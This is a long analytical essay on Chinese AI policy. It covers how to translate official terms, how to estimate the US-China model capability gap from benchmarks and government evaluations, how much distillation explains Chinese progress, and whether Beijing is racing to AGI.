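Chongqing's draft plan has a chapter headed 确保人工智能安全可控, which a translation program might render as "Ensure that AI is safe and controllable". A reader might conclude from this that the city's officials fear rogue AI. The reader can test that conclusion in four steps, most of which need little Chinese.

1. **Find the Chinese phrase.** Here it is 安全可控. Search with the characters, because English versions vary, and check whether Chinese writers use more than one term for the same thing. DigiChina's *Lexicon*, for example, found that the state institute CAICT used both 智能体 and 智能代理 for AI agents in a single report.
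2. **Compare earlier official uses**, preferably by the same body or one above it. In the 2017 national plan the State Council wanted AI to develop within 安全可控 limits, in a passage about its effects on jobs and social ethics.
3. **Try rival renderings.** The heading could mean that AI should be safe and under human command, secure and under government supervision, or secure and independent of foreign suppliers.
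4. **See whether the conclusion survives each of them.** The idea that Chongqing's officials fear rogue AI survives only the first. A more modest conclusion, that they intend to regulate AI, survives all three, because the headings within the chapter cover legal rules, risk prevention and supervision by category.

The steps then neither prove nor refute the fear of rogue AI. Someone who reads Chinese should check the text under those headings for 失控 ("loss of control"), since a mention of it would reopen the question.

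## Estimating how far Chinese AI is behind

A capability gap is the number of months between a US model and a Chinese model first reaching the same measured performance. Anyone with test scores and release dates can calculate one without knowing Chinese, but the estimates vary widely. In July 2026 a blogger applied two widely used indexes to the same Chinese model, Kimi K3, and got gaps of about six weeks and about five months.

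### Calculating a gap

A single benchmark covers one kind of work, so estimates of overall capability usually combine several. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. The index gives each model a capability score, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. In the usual form of this method, which comes from educational testing, a model with capability *c* should score

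1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *d* and slope *a*. When *c* equals *d*, the model should score 50%. A steep slope means that a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, so a model doesn't have to take every test.

Here are three of Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026:

| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI |
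|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind (US) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI (China) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

GPT-5 fell just short of K2.6's score and Gemini 3 Pro passed it. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives a gap of five months, and counting from GPT-5 gives a little over eight. American developers must have reached K2.6's level at some point between the two releases, so the first figure is probably too low and the second is too high. A straight line between the two American scores reaches K2.6's score of 151.6 in late September 2025, which makes the gap almost seven months.

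Another method converts the difference in scores into time. According to Epoch AI, the best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. K2.6 scored 6.1 points less than GPT-5.4 Pro, the top American model on the list when K2.6 came out. That difference is about five months of progress at that rate.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which on its own would place the model anywhere from eight months behind to level with the best American model on the list. But the American models have similarly wide ranges, and some of the error is probably common to all the scores, so the gap is likely to be less uncertain than either score.

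All these figures are estimates of how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese one is now. A forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model, and it can be much longer. Scaling01 estimated that K3 was about five months behind, but projected that no Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its announcement in April 2026.

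### Why estimates differ

The American and British governments test Chinese models themselves, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both bodies have tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released in June 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) report the findings. In the table, "cyber" means skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks.

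| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, from 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | About 4 months |
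| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, preliminary ECI | About 5 months |

Epoch AI's two averages cover different periods and different groups of models, so they don't show that the gap fell from seven months to four. The four-month figure also depends on the method. Epoch AI puts the same open-weight lag at 8 points, which would be almost seven months at the usual rate of 14 points a year. Both estimates can be right if American models had recently improved faster than usual.

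Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. On CAISI's three tests of advanced high-school mathematics, GLM-5.2 came within 1.5 percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but both scored above 95%, and tests this easy can't separate strong models. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't train their models on the questions.

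The two estimates for Kimi K3 differ for a similar reason. Scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and these are K3's strengths. In mathematics, early results put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The blogger worked out K3's ECI score before Epoch AI published one, so that estimate may change.

Chinese developers usually report smaller gaps than American testers do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two Anthropic models, one less than three weeks old and the other two months old. DeepSeek admitted to a larger gap for V4. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as giving a lag of about three to six months, while CAISI found eight. Developers have an obvious reason to choose tests that their models do well on, but CAISI's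 choices also reflect its location in the United States. All nine benchmarks in its GLM-5.2 report were built by American organisations or based on American student contests, and none measures how well a model works in Chinese. CAISI's figures are therefore a better guide to competition in software or hacking than to which model a hospital in Chengdu should use.

Small choices in how a test is run also affect the estimate. For the mathematics questions, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and the model's scores were 5–10% lower without it. A foreign tester who didn't use the prompt would have underestimated the model.

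Most estimates also compare models by their public release dates, which may be long after the models were finished. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, six weeks before the company announced it. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert guesses that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, the gap between the best models inside the companies is wider than the gap between released ones. Chinese companies may also have better models than they release. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, calling it "arrogant and foolish" for Americans to rule this out. Outside tests can't settle how good either country's unreleased models are.

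A gap measured in months also leaves out price. UK AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In one pair, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents, so a user could run the DeepSeek model more than 40 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt. But the result depends on which American model is used. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, DeepSeek was better value on five of seven benchmarks and cost up to 41% more on the other two.

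### Forecasts from 2017 to 2024

Western observers at first overestimated China. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview from June 2023, Ding recalled that many of them took the State Council's 2017 AI plan as proof that China already led the field. The plan was a list of goals, but prominent people called it a Sputnik moment.

In 2019 Ding used Chinese-language essays to correct this. Besides the one about Tencent's few algorithm engineers, he cited an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, which argued that only Baidu and Huawei were "really doing AI" and that few Chinese companies made the chips and basic software that everyone else's AI depended on. Ding blamed the exaggeration on the language barrier, sensational journalism, and interest groups that overstated on purpose.

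Western commentators made the same mistake with Wu Dao 2.0, a language model they took as a sign of bigger and stronger Chinese AI. Ding pointed out that its developers had released no paper and given the public no way to use the model. Since nobody outside could test it, reading Chinese would have helped little in assessing it.

By 2023 some observers were making the opposite error. They expected censorship and American limits on chip exports to hold China back for years. Ding's interview contains a careful version of the argument about censorship. He had measured how long Chinese labs took to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and found a lag of one and a half to two years. He then gave reasons why catching up would be hard:

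- The government made companies responsible for politically sensitive output, which would be a "huge burden" for anyone offering a chatbot to the public. He thought they might build tools for businesses instead.
- The best Chinese labs had to meet commercial targets, so they would invest in a new kind of model only after someone else had shown that it worked.
- In a review of 26 models, he had found no Chinese lab using human feedback to train a language model, the technique behind ChatGPT. He added that the review ended in 2022 and might have missed something.

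Chinese chatbots reached the market despite the regulatory burden. By January 2025, Chinese regulators had registered 302 generative AI services, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). The company judged that regulation slowed public products but was unlikely to impede frontier research. Chinese engineers also proved able to learn quickly a technique that had been missing from published papers in 2022. Ding had recognized this possibility, remarking that the principle looked easy to implement.

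Chip controls helped leave Chinese companies, particularly start-ups, short of computing power, as Chan told Congress. But it was a mistake, and a projection about capability, to assume that they needed as much of it as American companies had used. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet K2.5 scored only 1.8 points lower. The computing estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and K2.5 came out almost six months later, when everyone's methods had improved.

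DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China as going from up to five years behind to a few months behind almost overnight. The largest gap Epoch AI has found since 2023 is 14 months, so if China was ever five years behind, it was before 2023.

### DeepSeek and the language barrier

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 competed with o1, then OpenAI's best model of this kind. The following week the chip maker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss by any company in American history. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before.

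R1 was good, but it hadn't overtaken American models. Its ECI score lies between those of two OpenAI models that were one and four months old at the time. People were surprised that an unfamiliar Chinese company had come so close.

Language is a poor explanation for this, since DeepSeek wrote its technical papers in English. It had also released an earlier open-weight model, V3, in late December, so engineers abroad had about four weeks to download and test it before R1 appeared. Recorded Future compares the alarm to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American leaders had no reliable count of Soviet missiles until satellites supplied one, but the best evidence of DeepSeek's capability was free to download.

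Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave his interviews in Chinese. Foreign readers could have learned from them that the company was ambitious and worth watching, though a founder's ambitions are weak evidence of what his model can do. The language barrier may have delayed attention to DeepSeek, but it didn't hide the model. Ding's record also suggests that knowing Chinese helps only to a point. Reading Chinese helped him correct the exaggerations of 2019 about what companies were doing, but it didn't help him predict in 2023 how fast they would improve.

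### Estimates since DeepSeek

In May 2025 Recorded Future put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones, based mainly on Elo scores, which rank models by how often they win head-to-head comparisons. This estimate has held up well. The best Chinese model that July, from Alibaba, had an ECI score between those of two American models released in March and April, which makes the gap three to four months.

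A year later, official estimates of the gap were longer. CAISI's widely quoted estimate put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind, and in June David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Then GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared within five weeks of each other. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the commanding American lead was gone.

That headline relied mostly on K3's results in coding and in a ranking based on users' votes. A week later, the government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved attacking part of the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target,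 while the best American models gained it in about 20. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests. The testers called the results preliminary and did not estimate the gap in months.

Lambert gave a more moderate estimate in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. K3 may have continued the existing Chinese trend, since the blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the trend line. People who had followed the trend therefore had less reason to be surprised than people who remembered only the last official figure. That figure was for one company's model, and Gul counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, any of which may release a better one a few weeks later.

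In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing its weights to allow for safety tests. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's own scores, in which GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting software vulnerabilities (84.5% to 83.8%) but was far behind at exploiting them (54.4% to 78%). CAISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 57.2% on the exploitation test. Different people ran the tests, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable, but if they are, GLM-5.3 was a little more than four months behind on that task. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* cites some independent support for the coding claims, a test of difficult software projects that ranked GLM-5.3 second, behind Claude Fable 5.

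In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These reports point in opposite directions but may not conflict, because a percentage measures the distance between two scores, not the time needed to cover it. Percentages from different sources don't form a series either. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) had reported a gap of 2.7% in April, from Stanford's AI Index, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6%. Because Stanford's earlier figure was lower, China Daily's 3% can be a record low only if it uses a different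 measure.

### How much copying explains

Many Americans think Chinese companies keep up by copying. They usually mean distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies commonly distill their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about Chinese developers distilling American models without permission.

Some Chinese labs probably distil American models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of collecting millions of exchanges with its models through organised campaigns. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Thezvi adds that Moonshot would have good reason to distil even if it helped only a little. Fudan University's *America's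 "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that Washington is treating a widely accepted technique as theft, but this objection is about legitimacy and doesn't show that Chinese companies aren't distilling.

How much distillation helps is harder to establish. Scaling01 noticed that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index began rising faster than American ones between August and October 2025, and wondered whether large-scale distillation had started then. The blogger admits this is a poor test. Catching up is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what works, and Chinese labs may simply have concentrated on skills the index measures.

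A model's strengths and weaknesses don't show whether it was trained on another model's answers, either. Such a model might do well on familiar tasks and badly on the hardest or least familiar ones, as GLM-5.2 did on PortBench and K3 did on the browser attacks. But training hard for public benchmarks would produce the same pattern, and a shortage of computing power might too.

Distillation doesn't explain some results. According to Axios, K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages, though those models had been public for only 37 and seven days, respectively. Moonshot could have learned from older American models, but it had little time to copy these two. Z.ai says it made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by using more reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Lambert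 points out that distilling another model doesn't provide these tasks or the computer systems that run them at scale. He thinks quick releases matter most, followed by a narrower focus on coding and skilled staff. He also hears that American data companies sell training tasks to Chinese labs, which would make the labs dependent on American suppliers even though they aren't copying American models in this way.

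How much a Chinese company copied from American models doesn't matter for measuring the gap, since a model that can break into a network is equally dangerous however its developer trained it. It does matter for forecasting, because a company that relied mainly on copying would struggle to take the lead and would fall further behind if it lost access to American models.

The explanation becomes projection when it rests on the belief that Chinese engineers could not have done the work themselves. The US Navy's weapons bureau reasoned this way when it dismissed the oxygen torpedo. One sign of such projection is that people treat any result as support for their theory, taking a weak Chinese model as evidence that China is behind and a strong one as evidence that it stole. Lambert, who has visited Tsinghua University and thinks highly of Z.ai, admits to a milder form. His reaction to GLM-5.3 was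 partly "denial", a feeling that the models couldn't be as good as they looked.

In spring 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together to block distillation, and the White House issued a memorandum against it. If copying is the main cause of Chinese progress, that progress should slow once the blocking works. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months later and showed no sign of a slowdown, but this is weak evidence, because Z.ai might have collected what it needed earlier, and Lambert writes that American companies had still not closed some simple ways of extracting their models' reasoning. If progress did slow, it would be hard to tell whether the blocking was the reason unless Chinese access to chips had stayed the same.

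## Judging whether Beijing is racing to AGI

In April 2025 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party, held a study session on AI. Xi Jinping told them to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". He did not mention AGI, but analysts have used the session to support three different accounts of whether China is racing towards it. Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, took Xi's words as tacit approval of AGI as a goal. In *China's AI Strategy*, Will Rinehart (2025) pointed to state television's headline, which called for an "application-oriented approach", and concluded that Beijing cares more about using AI than about reaching AGI. Zilan Qian noted in ChinaTalk that Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the officials, thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive and act in the physical world.

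Benchmarks can't settle this disagreement, because a company will usually build the best model it can whatever its government wants.

### AGI and adoption together

In October 2025 Johnson argued that the Party-state treats frontier research and wide adoption as "two inseparable pillars" of one strategy. Adoption brings growth and political support fairly soon, while research could eventually give China an AGI that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. If he is right, official enthusiasm for AI in factories and hospitals is not evidence against an AGI programme.

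His best evidence is the institutes and programmes that public bodies have set up. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for 通用人工智能, the disputed term for AGI, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai launched a programme that treated embodied and brain-inspired intelligence, among others, as branches of AGI. Some of these bodies may have given ordinary AI projects a fashionable label, but they are unlikely to have done all this if they thought AGI was impossible.

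Johnson's evidence about national leaders is weaker, because he often infers AGI ambitions from texts that don't mention AGI. He admits that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech but says the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to plan general-purpose and industry-specific large models together, and Johnson concluded that AGI was now part of national industrial strategy. He drew a similar conclusion from AI+, the State Council's August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, which doesn't mention AGI either. He also quotes the head of Alibaba calling AGI a certainty as a sign of what the Party-state believes.

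Other researchers support the general idea. Replying to American writers who had praised China for concentrating on practical uses, CSET agreed that China was ahead in adopting AI but said it had "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes institutes that expose AI to real-world problems partly to make it more general, so in Wuhan, at least, adopting AI can also be a form of AGI research.

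### Adoption first

*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) makes the fullest case that Beijing is not racing. Chan accepts that many Chinese company heads want AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's Wu Yongming expects AI to advance beyond AGI to a superintelligence that improves itself. But Chan argues that officials lack urgency about AGI, and he gives three reasons why.

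One reason is doubt about the pace of progress. In February 2026 Microsoft's head of AI predicted that most white-collar work would be automated within 12 to 18 months. A senior DeepSeek researcher, in what Chan calls a rare warning, estimated that AI would take over human work in 10 to 20 years. Another reason is that Chinese experts don't expect the first country to reach AGI to win permanently. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a method once somebody has shown it works. Finally, Chan thinks officials see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, useful in every industry but not a break in human history. In the *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

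Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near. They wrote that the real race is among American companies, which use the fear of a Chinese AGI to justify racing.

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, but this is poor evidence of what China wants. Chinese companies are short of chips and capital, so even one that very much wants AGI may be unable to match American spending. In Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan puts the planned spending of four American technology companies at $650 billion in 2026. Z.ai, one of the Chinese companies most openly committed to AGI, had raised about $2 billion in total, according to Transformer.

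One of Chan's documents also supports the other side. After the Politburo used the term 通用人工智能 at a 2023 meeting, the *People's Daily* explained the term by contrasting it with AI built for a single task, so Chan reads it as "general AI" rather than AGI. But the newspaper also called this kind of AI "strong AI", a traditional name for human-level AI, and wrote that it could draw inferences as a person does.

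Evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. In May Yu Xiaohui, the head of the state institute CAICT, wrote in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* that leading Chinese teams can often catch up on a key technology within one or two generations of models. Someone who believes this has less reason to fear coming second. But Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, reported a Chinese academic's warning that China must not lose the race. *Qiushi* carries much more authority than one academic, and in November it published a warning about an "intelligence explosion" that could threaten human survival, as jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*. The journal presented this as a danger, not a goal, but it is now harder to argue that official China sees AI as just another technology like electricity.

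### AGI through robots

Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced that it is close or decisive. She thinks interest is stronger among scientists and companies, many of whom expect to reach AGI by a different route from the American one.

At the leading American companies, the usual theory is recursive self-improvement. AI systems become good enough at programming and research to build their successors, which then build better ones. This happens inside data centres and could go very fast. Many Chinese researchers instead describe a loop that runs through the physical world:

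1. **Multimodal perception.** A model learns from images, video and sound as well as text. Yan Junjie, the head of the AI company MiniMax, says that AGI is inherently multimodal.
2. **A world model.** The system learns to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. It can then test a plan in simulation before trying it. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-affiliated lab, describes this as a move from predicting the next word to predicting "the next state of the world".
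3. **Embodiment.** Engineers put the system in a robot, which handles real objects. Real surroundings are more complicated than simulated ones, so the robot meets situations that a simulation would leave out.
4. **Feedback into training.** The results of the robot's actions become a training signal. Engineers update the model, the robot tries again, and the cycle repeats.

Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, described the whole loop in an interview shortly before the company went public, so he had a commercial reason to sound ambitious. Scientists with less commercial incentive have said similar things. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began studying embodied AI in the 1980s, thinks AI must first interact with people through language, then with virtual worlds and finally with the physical one. The argument for the last step, as Wu of Alibaba puts it, is that written data contain only what people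 have already expressed. A machine that acts in the world can learn things nobody has written down.

The theory also suits China's circumstances. China has plenty of factories to train robots in but not enough advanced chips, and a slow route to AGI would give its chip makers time to catch up. Qian doesn't think this makes the belief insincere. She suspects that the shortage of chips, the government's wish for practical results and real scientific conviction developed together.

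Qian's evidence that these ideas have reached China's top leaders is suggestive. The 2026 Five-Year Plan includes embodied AI and swarm intelligence in the same sentence as 通用人工智能, and a prominent scientist had linked groups of agents to AGI in a speech the year before. Zheng briefed the Politburo, but Qian doesn't report that he mentioned AGI. Officials may also be influencing researchers, since she describes state-backed labs that present AGI research as part of AI+ to win official support. Officials probably want robots mainly because China's workforce is shrinking.

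Chinese researchers also disagree about the route. DeepSeek is working on multimodal models but shows little interest in robots, while Z.ai treats AI that writes code as central. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", which doesn't require a body. It also casts serious doubt on the idea that robots offer a way round the chip shortage, because Chinese robot makers are strong in hardware but weak in software and training, the parts of the work that need scarce chips.

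### Looking for the wrong words

Qian warns that Western analysts search Chinese speeches and plans for "AGI" or "recursive self-improvement" and treat the absence of those terms as a lack of ambition. Chinese labs can do the same work without using either term, because automating programming and research is useful whatever one believes about AGI.

Qian gives two examples. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, described a system that records how AI agents use tools in real tasks and feeds those records back into training. The institute said the system had also discovered, in two days, more than 100 new neural network architectures (designs for how the parts of a model connect). It presented this work as research on "agentic capability" that would help meet the government's AI+ targets. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as a purely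 commercial company, said AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Qian believes most technical readers would say both were attempting recursive self-improvement.

The examples show that a search for American terms can miss important work. They are less convincing as evidence of recursive self-improvement. A count of 100 architectures does not show how good they were. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know whether any of them beat existing designs in a large model, and whether the institute then used that architecture to build a better version of the system. MiniMax's 80% is the share of code AI wrote, but people may still have chosen the experiments, and some of the code may have run apps rather than trained models.

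The Shanghai institute called its method a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环), so a reader who knew to search for 自进化 could have found it. But searching for similar words also produces false alarms. In his *Qiushi* article, Yu wrote that AI was moving towards "self-evolution" (自主进化), but the paragraph that follows is mostly about companies releasing new models more often.

American readers can also describe Chinese work with terms the work itself doesn't use. In *Import AI 482*, Jack Clark wrote that a new Chinese benchmark would help China "do its own form of RSI" (recursive self-improvement). The benchmark tests how well AI can write the low-level programs that Huawei's chips need. Clark may be right about where such work leads, but Chinese developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips would need those programs even if they weren't pursuing RSI.

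Chinese labs have spoken more openly since Qian's examples. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that the lead developer of Xiaomi's models told a state-backed forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. By November, jacquesthibs found Chinese lab leaders discussing recursive self-improvement openly. Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the concept "a very plain idea". An analyst who waited for labs to use these terms would have noticed the work months late.

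Even so, the Shanghai and MiniMax cases aren't enough to choose between the three accounts, because a company that only wanted to sell software would also automate its programming. The cases weaken any argument that relies on the absence of the word AGI, including part of Chan's, but they don't show that anyone in Beijing ordered a race.

### Projection, assumed difference and self-interest

Johnson risks projecting American motives onto China when he assumes that an official who wants frontier research must want AGI, as an executive in San Francisco probably would. He also risks assuming too much difference between the two countries when he treats Alibaba, the city of Shanghai and the Politburo as a single actor. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025.

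Chan warns Washington against projecting its own race onto Beijing. But the signs he looks for in a secret Chinese race are that the government takes over companies' data centres and closes their models. This is an American idea of a state project, modelled on the Manhattan Project. American companies are racing to AGI without such a project, and Chinese companies could do the same.

The adoption-first account can also exaggerate the difference between the countries. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described China, unlike America, as "obsessed with state control and adoption". Such accounts often compare Chinese officials with American executives. Chinese executives talk about AGI much as American ones do, and some American officials are as sceptical as those in Beijing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful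 and now effectively proven wrong". Qian's account needs the same caution, because Google DeepMind and other American labs are building world models too.

American companies have profited from the claim that China is racing. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, and cited competition with China to argue for looser copyright rules and more data centres.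 Military contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI made similar arguments while winning large Pentagon contracts.

Others benefit from the view that Beijing isn't racing. Nvidia, which calls export controls "misguided", wants to sell chips to China. Graylin, who argues for narrower controls, spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses there. Beijing gains if foreigners believe this view, because it weakens the case for restricting China's access to chips. Qian concludes that outsiders need to understand Chinese technical thinking better, which would create work for people with her skills.

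A writer's interest in a conclusion is a reason to check the evidence, but doesn't refute it. Rinehart, at the American Enterprise Institute, and the Wire China article agree that Beijing puts adoption first, but draw opposite policy lessons. Rinehart worries that America concentrates too much on AGI research and regulation, while the article favors more cooperation on AI risks. Their agreement is therefore unlikely to come from a shared political aim. The Transformer article adds less independent support than it seems to, because it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

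### Signs that would separate the three accounts

How officials use scarce chips, money and models is better evidence of whether Beijing is racing to AGI than how they describe their goal. The table lists what we would expect to see under each account.

| Sign | AGI with adoption | Adoption first | AGI through robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Officials reserve many for a few frontier labs | Officials spread them across industries | World models and robots receive a growing share |
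| State investment | Investors demand stronger general models | Investors demand sales, jobs and wider use | Investors pay for robot data to train general models |
| Official targets | Dates or tests for AGI | Numbers of people and firms using AI | Milestones for machines that learn by acting |
| Strongest models | Officials keep some inside China | Companies release or sell them abroad | Either |

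Chan proposed chip imports as a sign of racing, because a government in a hurry would buy as many Nvidia chips as it could. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing made companies seek approval to buy it, and Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that China had bought none. But Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on newer Nvidia chips, through partners abroad. A government that wanted to build AGI without relying on foreign suppliers might also limit imports to help its own chip makers, so low imports are stronger evidence against a sprint than against Johnson's longer project.

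Chan also saw no sign that Beijing was centralising computing power. The Five-Year Plan does call for coordinating where data centres are built, but that is very different from deciding which labs may use them. A contributor to DigiChina's forum explains the coordination as an attempt to stop local officials wasting money on data centres.

State investment is harder to interpret. In May 2026, ETO listed a report that China's state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a financing round for DeepSeek, which would be the fund's first public investment in a Chinese LLM company. By August, Graylin was describing DeepSeek as partly state-owned. Johnson could reasonably cite this as support for his view, because DeepSeek says it wants AGI. But the fund exists to support Chinese chips and may simply want an important customer for them.

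The greatest change since Chan wrote concerns openness. He argued in February that a government racing to AGI would push companies to close their models, and that Beijing was promoting open ones. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them online. Six days later, an account affiliated with state media announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

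Chan had said that a shift on openness would deserve attention, and this is a partial one that so far looks more like licensing than closure. Refusing to register a company's strongest model while approving its weaker ones would be much better evidence that officials saw a lead in frontier AI as something to protect. Officials could also change course quickly. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* thought Beijing regarded AI as a normal technology in July 2026 but would adapt if it met something "a lot more scary".

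The most useful evidence on Qian's account would be how labs use the data that robots collect, which robot sales figures would not show. If labs use the data only to make better robots, the effort is industrial policy and fits Chan's account just as well. If they train their general models on it, and those models improve at tasks unrelated to robotics, the loop is working as its supporters predict.

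## Assessing Chinese research and testing on AI safety

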